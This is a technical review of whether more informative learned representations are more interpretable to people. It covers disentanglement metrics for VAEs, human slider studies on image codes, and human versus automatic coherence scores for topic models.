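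A collapsed code has no information about any factor, so there is nothing in it to interpret. Just before collapse, the code keeps only whatever varies most in the pixels, much as Linsker noted of infomax. Setting β too low also causes problems. In the simplified linear model of *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023), a β below the level of background noise lets a spare coordinate fit that noise, so the coordinate carries information about the input, but useless information. In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) count a coordinate as informative when its average KL exceeds a threshold, but warn that this does not show what the coordinate means. They also argue that tabular data, which have less redundancy than images, may need a looser limit.

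### Scoring a code against known factors

To compare such methods without relying on pictures, researchers use artificial datasets in which they know every factor. Chen, Li and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor v_k, it takes the two coordinates with the most information about that factor and computes

[I(z_first; v_k) − I(z_second; v_k)] / H(v_k)

MIG is the average gap over all factors. For code A, one coordinate has 1 bit about colour and the other has none, so the gap for colour is 1. The same holds for shape, so MIG is 1. For code B, neither coordinate alone has any information about colour, so the gap for colour is 0. The gap for shape is 1, so MIG is 0.5, although the two codes carry the same 2 bits.

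DCI, the 2018 scheme by Eastwood and Williams, measures informativeness separately from disentanglement. It trains a predictor of each factor on the whole code and records how much the predictor relies on each coordinate. The disentanglement score is high if each coordinate matters for only one factor, and the completeness score is high if each factor depends on only one coordinate. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictors.

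A third code, C, shows why the distinction is useful. Its first coordinate has a different value for each of the four pictures, and its second is constant.

| Code | First coordinate | Second coordinate | MIG | DCI disentanglement | Factors predictable from whole code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Colour | Shape | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| B | Colour XOR shape | Shape | 0.5 | 0.31 | Yes |
| C | Colour and shape | Constant | 1 | 0 | Yes |

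The figure of 0.31 depends on the colour predictor using both coordinates of B equally. Code C gets a perfect MIG because each factor has a single best coordinate, even though both factors share that coordinate. DCI detects this sharing, but it gives the first coordinate of B a perfect individual disentanglement score because only the colour predictor uses it. A person looking at that coordinate alone would learn nothing about colour.

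Besides informativeness (about the input) and interpretability (relative to a named factor), which the background section covered, Do and Tran define separability. It requires that two coordinates share no information about the input:

I(x;z₁) + I(x;z₂) − I(x;z₁,z₂) = 0

Code B passes this test, since 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Its coordinates are informative and separable, and its only flaw is that the XOR coordinate matches no factor. Do and Tran also count a coordinate as partially interpretable if it determines a factor but holds other information too. The first coordinate of C meets this condition for both colour and shape.

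They also point out that pure noise coordinates are perfectly independent, so a score that measured only independence would favour a collapsed code. A coordinate can also get a perfect DCI score while carrying information that no label covers, so they consider DCI suitable only for toy datasets with a complete list of factors.

### Twelve thousand models

The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues is simple to show with a VAE's Gaussian prior. If z₁ follows colour and z₂ follows size, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which mix colour and size but are still independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images with the same probabilities. For other smooth distributions, one can reshape each coordinate into a Gaussian, rotate, and reshape back. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled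 Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data would not help tell the original code from the rotated one.

A VAE can sometimes favor the readable version over a rotated one, as Burgess and colleagues describe. If z₁ and z₂ have different amounts of noise, rotating them makes the noise correlated, which the standard encoder can't produce. If the noise is equal, rotating them doesn't increase the loss. Any preference for the readable version therefore comes from the encoder's design and from how much each factor happens to matter for reconstruction.

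Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, including β-VAE and β-TCVAE, with six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the seed, which sets the random starting point of training, and a model with a poor setting often outscored one with a good setting because it had a luckier seed.

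In their test most relevant to whether informative codes are more interpretable, they tried to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. They used reconstruction error, the KL term and similar quantities, which are the usual stand-ins for informativeness. Some of these correlated with the disentanglement scores on some datasets, but not consistently. Reusing good settings from a labelled dataset barely helped. When both the dataset and the score changed, the reused settings did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9% of the time.

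Except for modularity, the six scores all correlated with one another, strongly on three datasets and mildly on the others. MIG and DCI disentanglement agreed especially closely. The scores could still share a flaw, since all of them depend on the same list of factors. Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable sign that models with better scores needed fewer examples to learn a later task. Higher scores sometimes went with better accuracy, but the researchers could not rule out that the scores were partly measuring informativeness.

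Stronger training penalties made the sampled codes less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the means μ_j as the representation, and for nearly all methods, stronger penalties made these more correlated.

### Adding labels or structure

The theorem applies to learning from unlabelled data with no further assumptions, so one response is to add some labels or assumptions. Weak labels could be pairs of images known to differ in only one factor. A single pair is enough to choose between codes A and B. Going from a red circle to a red square changes one coordinate of A but both coordinates of B, so selecting the code with fewer changes gives A.

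*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) adds structure to the code without using labels. The autoencoder rounds each coordinate to one of ten learned values, and a strong weight penalty favours simple mappings. The idea is that if the decoder has only a few possible values as input, each value will tend to have a consistent meaning.

They also proposed InfoMEC, a set of three scores. Modularity is high when each coordinate carries information about only one factor. Explicitness is high when a linear model can predict the factors from the whole code. Compactness is high when the information about each factor is in a single coordinate. Hsu and colleagues point out that MIG measures only compactness, which explains its perfect score for code C. Code B gets an explicitness of 0.5 because no linear model can undo the XOR. Its modularity is undefined because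 the XOR coordinate has no information about either factor, so the formula divides zero by zero.

On 3D Shapes, a dataset of computer-drawn objects in a room, the results were:

| Method | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Quantised autoencoder | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

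All four models reconstructed the images almost perfectly. A linear model could also recover the factors about equally well from the plain and quantised autoencoders' codes, yet the modularity of those codes differed by more than a factor of two. This comparison is close to a direct test of the report's question, with modularity as a proxy for how interpretable a code is to a person, and informativeness explains very little of the difference. Without the weight penalty, the quantised model's modularity fell to 0.69.

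The gains were less uniform on the other three datasets, and on one of them β-VAE equalled the quantised model's modularity. Hsu and colleagues do not prove that their method recovers the true factors, and they say they don't understand why it works so well. They also concede that it may suit the benchmarks because the code and the benchmarks' factors both take discrete values.

### Reading a code for starlight

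Mutual information with known quantities can also help work out what an existing code represents. Piras, Peiris and colleagues (2023), in *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability*, examined a β-VAE that another group had trained on about 7,000 spectra, mostly of stars. They took the six of the code's 128 coordinates that varied most and estimated each one's mutual information with six known quantities, such as the star's temperature and mass.

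Their estimator, GMM-MI, fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the joint values of a coordinate and a physical quantity, then computes the mutual information of the fitted mixture. Repeating the fit on resampled data gives an error bar, so we can tell a weak link from chance.

Coordinate 124 closely tracked radial velocity, the speed at which the star moves towards or away from Earth. Coordinate 85 mixed temperature with mass. This may be hard to avoid, since hotter stars are often heavier and a code with independent coordinates has no obvious way to keep two correlated properties apart. None of the six coordinates was strongly linked to metal content, the thickness of air in the line of sight or the signal-to-noise ratio. The method gave a physical meaning to some of the most active coordinates, but it can only match them to properties already on the astronomers' list.

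### Whether the scores track anything useful

Recent work gives more reason to be cautious about the scores. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built codes by hand so that they knew the right answer in advance. They checked whether each score ignores correlations between factors, falls only when a code loses a factor that the others can't supply, ignores spare coordinates, and gives about zero for random noise. No score they tested met all four requirements. MIG failed the first three and partly met the last.

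Some of the errors were large. For codes that blended five factors in every coordinate, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates per factor grew from 1.5 to 10, although the factors were just as mixed. Pure noise scored 0.83 on MCC, a correlation-based metric, in one setting with half as many coordinates as samples. MCC was the most common metric in the 62 papers that Joshi and colleagues reviewed, appearing in 25. Their tests used artificial codes, so it is unclear how often these errors occur with trained models.

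Attempts to validate the scores often rely on measures closely related to the scores themselves. Lang and colleagues propose an index that doesn't require known factors, and support it partly by showing that it agrees with older scores that do require them. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) compares DCI scores with interpretability in systems that recommend products or films. But it measures interpretability by applying feature-importance methods to the same classifiers that produce the DCI scores, so some agreement might arise from the shared classifiers alone. Neither comparison involves a person trying to use the code. The slider study in the next section adds such a test for MIG and DCI.

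## The slider study: testing image codes on people

MIG, DCI and similar scores compare a code with a list of known factors, on the assumption that people will understand a code that matches the list. Ross and colleagues tested that assumption by giving people codes with high and low scores and measuring how well they could use each code.

### Matching a picture with five sliders

Each question in the slider task starts with two codes, z and z′, drawn from the codes of real examples. The participant adjusts the coordinates of z until its picture matches the picture for z′, while a percentage on the screen shows how closely the two agree. In the first experiments, 90% counted as a match, and participants could skip a question after 30 seconds.

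Those experiments used two artificial datasets. dSprites contains small black-and-white images of a single shape, and five factors determine each image: the shape, its size, its rotation and its horizontal and vertical position. Ross and colleagues made the other dataset, Sinelines, themselves. Its examples are curves of 64 points with the formula

x_t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

so the factors are the slope and height of a line and the amplitude, frequency and phase of a wave added to it.

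Ross and colleagues compared three models, each with five coordinates. The first, the "ground truth" model, uses the five factors themselves as its code. For Sinelines the formula turns the factors into a curve, and for dSprites the researchers trained a decoder to draw the image from them. The second is a plain autoencoder, which learns only to compress its input and rebuild it. The third is an ordinary VAE. For each dataset, 15 workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk answered five questions with each model.

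| Dataset | Model | DCI | MIG | Questions solved | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

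On both datasets, ranking the models by the share of questions people solved gives the same order as DCI and MIG. The gap between the autoencoder and the ground truth is far too large to be chance, even after correcting for the study's 435 statistical tests. The VAE's middle place is less certain, because its differences from the other two models are not significant after that correction. On dSprites, people even accumulated slightly more squared error while working with the VAE than with the autoencoder. Three models can be ordered in only six ways, so a matching order on one dataset is weak evidence for the scores.

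The two VAEs have the same DCI score, but participants found the Sinelines VAE about as easy as the ground truth and the dSprites VAE nearly as hard as the autoencoder. Comments from a pilot study, in which three students thought aloud, suggest why. The Sinelines VAE had one slider for slope and another for height. In the dSprites VAE, two sliders moved the shape diagonally, which confused the student who tried it.

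Other scores may match human judgment less well. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) reports almost perfect results on the metric that Higgins and colleagues introduced with β-VAE, even though visual inspection showed that the models had learned only about two of five coordinates well.

### Guessing one coordinate

Ross and colleagues gave other participants a simpler test, closer to the usual way of measuring interpretability. Participants saw one picture and said whether a hidden coordinate was low, medium or high. To help them decide, they also saw other pictures, either grouped into those three ranges or arranged in rows along which the coordinate increased. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

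With grouped pictures, the differences between models were again not significant after the correction. On dSprites, participants answered correctly 61% of the time for the autoencoder, 76% for the VAE and 75% for the ground truth. On Sinelines, the autoencoder scored highest at 81%, compared with 67% for the VAE and 65% for the ground truth. Participants were about equally confident with every model.

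The task was flawed because people could answer without knowing what the coordinate meant. One student in the pilot began by forming hypotheses about the coordinates but found the hypotheses irrelevant to the decision. The others just matched pictures by eye. Matching was easy with the Sinelines autoencoder because its examples of high and low values varied so little that the right group was sometimes obvious.

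The ground truth codes had the opposite problem. A phase near 0 and a phase near 2π give almost the same wave, so even someone who understood the coordinate perfectly would have to guess whether its value was low or high. And when the wave's amplitude is small, changing its frequency hardly alters the curve.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a related flaw in an established test for vision models. Participants see images that strongly activate a unit and images that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with moderately activating ones, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy was still 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, above the 50% expected from guessing, because people could rule out an image by seeing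 what the unit does not respond to. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the original test, by 83% to 80%, but ViT-B/32 scores higher when both are measured from these baselines.

### Handwritten digits

MNIST has no list of true factors, so nobody can compute MIG or DCI for it. Ross and colleagues used the slider task on MNIST to compare methods reputed to produce interpretable codes. They added InfoGAN, β-TCVAE and a semi-supervised β-TCVAE. The semi-supervised model was trained with the digit labels, and participants chose its digit with a separate set of buttons. Ross and colleagues lowered the threshold for a match to 75% and had fifteen people per model answer seven questions each.

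| Model | Code size | Reconstruction error | Questions solved | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 15.5 | 38% | 5.6 |
| VAE | 5 | 16.2 | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | – | 51% | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 25.4 | 62% | 5.0 |
| Semi-supervised | 5 | 20.8 | 73% | 3.4 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 7.2 | 35% | 5.3 |
| Semi-supervised | 10 | 20.7 | 71% | 4.4 |

InfoGAN did only slightly better than the autoencoder, and the gap could easily be chance, since each model was tested on only 15 people, who differed widely. Participants also rated the two about equally difficult. Several people never realised that they could use the buttons for the discrete part of the InfoGAN and semi-supervised codes, which may have worsened both models' results. Still, this is the only test of InfoGAN covered here in which people other than its creators had to use its code, and it provides little support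 for the claim that the code is interpretable.

β-TCVAE did better than the ordinary VAE, as its disentanglement scores on artificial data would predict. Ross and colleagues present this as the first evidence that methods which improve those scores also help people with real images. The direction is right, but the clearest contrast in the data is between the autoencoder and the semi-supervised model, and much of the latter's advantage came from its labels. All ten students in a separate think-aloud study remarked in some way on being able to choose the digit.

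The same study gives better evidence that success was related to understanding. Only about one student in five could name any of the autoencoder's coordinates, while all could name at least one in the β-TCVAE or the semi-supervised model. Students often agreed on the names, too. Several independently wrote "rotate" or something similar for the same slider.

With the autoencoder, the students mostly resorted to moving one slider at a time and watching the percentage rise. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation while doing it. So a person can match the target without understanding the sliders, a concern raised in the background section, but this method was slow and often failed.

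The success rate can also stay steady when understanding falls. When the semi-supervised code grew from five to ten coordinates, students' agreement that they understood many of the coordinates fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5. The share of questions solved by the Mechanical Turk workers, a separate group, barely changed.

Ross and colleagues kept only the MNIST participants who solved at least one question, which was 88% of them for the ten-coordinate semi-supervised model and 42% for the ten-coordinate autoencoder. If we count the excluded people as having solved nothing, the semi-supervised model's score drops from 71% to about 62% and the autoencoder's from 35% to about 15%, so the exclusions made the gap look smaller.

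### Which codes kept more of the picture

The plain autoencoder learns only to preserve information, and people did worst with it on all three datasets. That objective doesn't guarantee that it was the most informative model, but the reconstruction errors on dSprites suggest it was. They were 6.5 for the autoencoder, 8.1 for the VAE and 8.9 for the ground truth. People found the ground truth most usable, followed by the VAE and then the autoencoder.

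But the figure for the ground truth is misleading, because the error comes from the decoder, which draws the shapes imperfectly. The five factors determine a dSprites image completely, so no code can carry more information about it. The ground truth code is also the easiest to use.

The comparison is cleaner on Sinelines. The autoencoder rebuilt the curves with much less error than the VAE (0.6 versus 3.3, with 0.0 for the ground truth), yet people solved 34% of the questions with the autoencoder and 63% with the VAE.

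Among the five-coordinate codes for MNIST, people solved the fewest questions with the two that had the lowest errors. Doubling the autoencoder's code to ten coordinates cut its error by more than half, but the median number of questions solved fell from three out of seven to one, the minimum for staying in the study. The semi-supervised model's training penalty left its extra coordinates with almost no information, so they hardly changed its error, and students labelled several of its sliders "nothing" or "ignore".

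The results don't show that keeping less makes codes more readable, because the task itself is easier when a code keeps less. The model generates both the target and the participant's picture. If a code preserves little, the model can produce only a narrow range of pictures, so a person moving sliders at random is more likely to hit the target. At the extreme, a collapsed code would generate the same picture every time, and everyone would get a perfect score without understanding the code.

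Ross and colleagues discuss a version of this objection and answer it with two comparisons. The semi-supervised model has a lower error than β-TCVAE, and people did better with it. The Sinelines ground truth loses nothing, and people did best with it. These comparisons convincingly show that a narrow range of pictures doesn't explain everything. It could still explain part of β-TCVAE's lead over the autoencoder, so the success rate should be reported with a measure of informativeness.

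One way around the problem is to hold the information fixed. In *Where and What?*, Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) rotated the axes of a code with one coordinate for wall colour and one for floor colour, so that each coordinate changed both colours. They used an image network to estimate how different neighbouring pictures would look to a person as one coordinate varied, and added up the differences. The total dipped whenever the axes lined up with the two colours.

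A score built on this idea needs no labels. Across trained dSprites models with enough active coordinates, it had a rank correlation of 0.72 with DCI and 0.66 with MIG. When nearly empty codes were included, the correlations fell to 0.44 and 0.49, because a code that captures only a few factors can also look simple. But Zhu and colleagues checked the score against MIG and DCI, and the slider study is almost the only reason to think those two metrics track human understanding.

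### Faces, animals and larger vision models

The slider study used simple pictures and small codes. It also seems to have trained only one network of each kind, and Locatello and colleagues found that the random seed often matters more than the choice of method. Later studies at least used realistic images.

In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) asked 138 people to match a target face using between one and ten sliders for StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates faces. The sliders controlled principal components, the directions in which the model's code varies most, so each additional slider let people control more of the variation between faces. Dang and colleagues hid the numerical distance to the target because participants in the earlier study had relied on it. Each extra slider raised the number of actions by about 19%, made the final match less accurate, and cut the odds of a better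 interpretability rating for individual sliders by about a third.

Codes with more information were again less interpretable, but the targets also became harder to match as sliders were added, and later components have subtler effects. Adding preview images along each slider made people's moves more purposeful but didn't detectably improve the final match.

In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the number of coordinates at eight and changed how much information they preserved. Their system divides the code into neighbourhoods of similar images and finds separate principal components for each. Six of these local components lose less information than eight components fitted to the whole code. Fifteen students recreated pictures of wild animals with both versions. They were about as accurate with the local version but took longer and used more actions, and they found it slightly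 unclear in both versions what each slider controlled. The two interfaces also differed in layout, so the coordinates may not have caused the extra time.

The slider task only works with models that generate images. To study models that recognise images instead, Colin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on six vision models and showed 377 people what individual units respond to. In one task, participants clicked where they expected the unit to respond in a new image. Chance performance would score 50, and the maximum was 100. The table shows this score and the explained variance for each sparse autoencoder.

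| Vision model | Explained variance | Location score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.715 | 80.3 |
| ViT-B | 0.715 | 86.0 |
| CLIP | 0.726 | 79.7 |
| DINOv2 | 0.802 | 71.0 |
| DINOv3 | 0.821 | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | 0.896 | 71.4 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.77, which could be chance with only six models. Explained variance is also measured against each model's own activations, and some models' activations may be easier to reconstruct. Colin and colleagues conclude only that reconstruction quality can't explain why people understood the two models trained with labels, ViT-S and ViT-B, better than most of the others. A much better predictor was how tightly a unit's response was concentrated in one part of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

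In a second task, participants described units in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest location score of the six, so the self-ratings in the slider study should also be read with some caution.

People may also find it easier to agree that a coordinate has no clear meaning than to agree on what kind of meaning it has. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), 432 participants labeled coordinates from vision models as semantic, visual, both or neither. The median reliability of their majority labels was 0.77 for "neither" and between 0.35 and 0.49 for the other three labels.

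Automatic scores can replace some of this human testing when the differences are large. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested a score that measures the similarity of the images that activate a unit, using 1,000 questions that compared pairs of units. People agreed with the score 93.5% of the time when the two units' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7% when they differed by less than 0.1.

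## Topic models: word statistics against human readers

When Ross and colleagues published the slider study in 2021, researchers had already been testing another kind of code, the topic model, on human readers for twelve years. A topic model describes each document in a large collection as a mix of topics, such as 60% topic 1, 30% topic 2 and 10% topic 3. Each topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and people usually read it as a list of its most probable words. For example, one model of *New York Times* articles had a topic that included "computer", "technology" and "internet", and another that included "film", "theater" and "director". Nobody specifies in advance what the topics should be about, but social scientists and historians treat them as categories and count how often each one occurs, so misreading a topic can undermine a study.

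### What held-out likelihood measures

Let θ_dk be the share of topic k in document d, and β_kw the probability of word w in topic k. The model gives each word in the document the probability

p(w|θ_d) = Σ_k θ_dk β_kw

The traditional way to score such a model is to hold back some documents, estimate the proportions for each one, and average log p(w|θ_d) over its words. This is the held-out likelihood. It works like a reconstruction score, because it measures how well a document's code predicts the document's own words. If H(W) is the entropy of a word drawn at random from the collection, the argument used for InfoGAN's bound gives

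I(W;θ) ≥ H(W) + E[log p(w|θ)]

The entropy H(W) is the same for every model of the same collection, so a higher likelihood raises the lower bound on how much information a model's topic proportions carry about a word.

The likelihood depends on the topics only through the sum over k, and different topics can give the same sum. Suppose a model has two topics, farming and film, and every document is between 25% and 75% farming. We could replace the topics with two blends, one three quarters farming and one quarter film, the other the reverse. A document that was 60% farming would become 70% the first blend and 30% the second, since 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6. Every word keeps its probability, so the likelihood doesn't change, but each topic is now about two subjects.

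### Spotting the intruder

In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested whether models with a higher likelihood had topics that made more sense to people. They trained three kinds of model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and on 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) makes no assumption about how topic proportions vary between documents. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes topics occur almost independently of one another. The correlated topic model (CTM) allows some topics to occur together more often than others.

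The word intrusion task is the intruder test from the background section. Each person saw a topic's five most probable words and an intruder that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. Random guessing would find the intruder one time in six. In the topic intrusion task, a person saw a document's title and first few sentences, along with four topics. Three were the document's most prominent topics according to the model, and the person had to pick out the fourth. The word task tests the topics, and the topic task tests their proportions in each document, which are the code itself. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk completed each set of tasks.

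The table shows the average log likelihood per word, where numbers closer to zero are better.

| Collection | Topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 50 | −7.321 | −7.334 | −7.338 |
| New York Times | 100 | −7.276 | −7.265 | −7.283 |
| New York Times | 150 | −7.248 | −7.247 | −7.238 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | −7.526 | −7.533 | −7.538 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | −7.463 | −7.439 | −7.475 |
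| Wikipedia | 150 | −7.427 | −7.387 | −7.436 |

CTM has the best likelihood in three of the six rows and is best in five on a related measure, how highly the model ranks the words that actually occur. The gaps per word are small, but they add up over a document. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, CTM leads LDA by 0.039 nats per word, or about 12 nats over an article of average length (300 words).

In contrast, CTM did worst overall on both human tasks, and LDA usually did best on word intrusion. Adding topics raised the likelihood of all three models but tended to lower their word intrusion scores. It hardly changed the topic intrusion scores of LDA and pLSI, but made CTM's worse. Chang and colleagues suggest that more fine-grained topics are less useful to people.

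These results clearly contradict the assumption that a better likelihood means more readable topics, but they are weaker evidence that it means less readable ones. Each trend line is based on three model sizes, and Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* that such comparisons need at least fifteen workers per topic. The word task may also have been unfair to CTM, because CTM finds related topics and an intruder from one of them can fit in with the other words.

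### From likelihood to word pairs

Human tests are too slow to repeat for every new model, so researchers looked for an automatic score that would match human judgments better than likelihood did. In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) asked nine people to rate 237 LDA topics, learned from news articles and books, from 1 (useless) to 3 (useful). All nine gave a 3 to a topic that began "space earth moon science scientist" and a 1 to one that began "soon short longer carried rest". According to Newman and colleagues, the useless topics were stable statistical features of the texts rather than accidents of training, so a topic can capture a real pattern even when people can't say what it is about.

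They then tried to predict the ratings with more than a dozen automatic measures. The most consistent was pointwise mutual information (PMI), the co-occurrence measure from the background section. For each of the 45 pairs among a topic's ten most probable words, they counted how often both words fell within the same ten-word stretch of Wikipedia. The pairs' average PMI had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the human ratings for both news and books. The raters' agreement with one another was 0.73 for news and 0.78 for books, so average PMI predicted the ratings about as well as a human rater did.

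Unlike the likelihood it replaced, PMI doesn't measure how much of a document the code preserves. A model could score well on PMI by copying word lists from an encyclopedia and giving every document the same topic proportions.

Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, tested normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) on the topics from Chang and colleagues' study. They also collected new ratings, about eight per topic. The table gives Pearson correlations, using word counts from a large collection of the same kind of text the topics came from.

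| Comparison | Wikipedia | News |
|---|---|---|
| NPMI and ratings, averaged over each model's topics | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| NPMI and ratings, topic by topic | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| One rater and the other raters, topic by topic | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| NPMI and word intrusion, topic by topic | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Ratings and word intrusion, topic by topic | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The figures in the top row come from only nine models per collection, and averaging over 50 or more topics removes most of the noise. But developers wanted a score so they could choose between models, and NPMI became the standard way to show that a new topic model was better than the old ones.

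### Why rare words score well

For two words v and w,

NPMI(v,w) = log[p(v,w) / (p(v)p(w))] / (−log p(v,w))

Here p(w) is the probability that w occurs in a given stretch of text, and p(v,w) is the probability that v and w both occur in it. NPMI is −1 for words that never occur together, 0 for words that are independent and 1 for words that only occur together. The base of the logarithm cancels, and the examples below use base 10.

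| Pair of words | Probability of each | Joint probability | PMI | −log p(v,w) | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, together 10% of the time | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Rare, together 10% of the time | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Rare, always together | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |

Lau and colleagues adopted the normalised score, NPMI, because plain PMI favours rare words. For example, raters gave full marks to both "cell hormone insulin muscle receptor" and "album band music release song". On a scale from 0 to 1, plain PMI gave the biology topic 0.61 and the music topic 0.37, while NPMI gave them 0.59 and 0.56.

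Normalising reduces this preference but doesn't remove it, as the first two rows of the table show. The words in each pair occur together 10% of the time, yet the rare pair scores nearly twice as high. Technical terms also have an advantage because they often appear only in texts on one subject and so tend to occur together, and the formula doesn't account for whether the reader knows them.

C_v, another popular score, proposed by Röder and colleagues in 2015, also uses NPMI. It represents each top word as a vector of its NPMI values with all the topic's top words, usually counted over windows of 110 words, and sums these vectors to represent the topic. The score is the average similarity between each word's vector and the topic's. Words that occur with the same other words can therefore count as related even if they seldom occur together.

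### A winner that people could not see

Lau and colleagues validated NPMI on older statistical models, but most later topic models were neural networks, and many used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Some common methods for learning embeddings amount to compressing a table of PMI values. Hoyle and colleagues point out that a model with access to such embeddings could get a good NPMI score without explaining the collection well to its users.

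In a survey of forty papers on neural topic models, every paper claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had tested that claim on people. Three quarters did not say explicitly which collection their word counts came from, although the choice affects the coherence score.

Hoyle and colleagues then ran the missing test. They trained LDA and two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with 50 topics each. They tried many settings of each model and kept the one with the highest NPMI. At least fifteen people rated each topic, and at least fifteen did the intrusion task for it.

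D-VAE clearly scored highest on NPMI, and LDA was clearly second. When people judged the topics, D-VAE did better on word intrusion but LDA did better on ratings, and the differences were small. Average ratings were between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3, and people found between 70% and 80% of the intruders.

The scores still tracked human judgement to some extent. The table gives their rank correlations with the human results, using word counts from Wikipedia, which generally worked best. It also gives false discovery rates, which Hoyle and colleagues estimated by repeatedly drawing two random sets of 50 topics and treating them as the output of two models. A false discovery occurs when the automatic score differs significantly between the sets but the human scores show no meaningful difference.

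| Human task | Topics from | Correlation, NPMI | Correlation, C_v | False discoveries, NPMI | False discoveries, C_v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word intrusion | New York Times | 0.43 | 0.45 | 34% | 30% |
| Word intrusion | Wikipedia | 0.36 | 0.34 | 33% | 38% |
| Rating | New York Times | 0.48 | 0.46 | 45% | 26% |
| Rating | Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.40 | 31% | 31% |

These correlations are well below the 0.56 to 0.74 that Lau and colleagues found for individual topics. They used ordinary correlations, which they say tend to be lower than rank correlations on this task, so the change of method can't explain the drop. The false discovery rate was 19% for the best combination of score and word counts, and 31% to 48% for NPMI. If a paper reports that its model has significantly higher NPMI, there is perhaps a one in three chance that readers would notice no difference.

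Familiarity with the words explains part of the mismatch between automatic and human scores. People said they knew most of a topic's words more than 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only about 70% of the time for D-VAE. Fewer readers tended to know the words in topics with higher NPMI or C_v (a correlation of −0.29), as expected from the formula. When Hoyle and colleagues dropped the answers of people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose substantially, but the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

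### Bad scores and bad tests

A disagreement between NPMI and people doesn't show which of them is wrong. Some of the largest disagreements in the study have different causes.

| First words of the topic | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| city, mayor, state, new_york | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
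| bedroom, room, bath, taxes | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |

The score is wrong for the topics about city government and healthcare. Nearly everyone could see what the words in these topics had in common, but related words don't always appear within ten words of each other.

The fault with the bedroom topic lies mainly in the human task. Its words come from property listings, a real and recognisable part of the newspaper. Out of context, "taxes" looks like an intruder next to "bedroom" and "bath", but a person who could see a few of the articles would probably understand the topic at once. The abbreviations in the last row come from company earnings reports. A financial journalist might find them clear, so it is hard to say whether this topic is bad or was just shown to the wrong readers.

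Lau and colleagues had found other problems with word intrusion. One list contained "business", "company", "corporation", "shareholder" and "loch". People rated the topic highly, but many wrongly chose "loch" as the intruder. In another case, the randomly chosen intruder, "singer", fit the topic, which was music. The task can also make a bad topic look good. Every participant spotted "unionist" among "choice", "count", "give", "i.e." and "simply" because it was so different from the other words, even though those words had no subject in common.

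In Lau and colleagues' data, the two human tests, ratings and word intrusion, agreed with each other only about as well as NPMI agreed with either. A low correlation with a human test is therefore partly due to the test itself. The strongest evidence against NPMI comes from topics that do well on both human tests but score low on NPMI, like the two at the top of the table.

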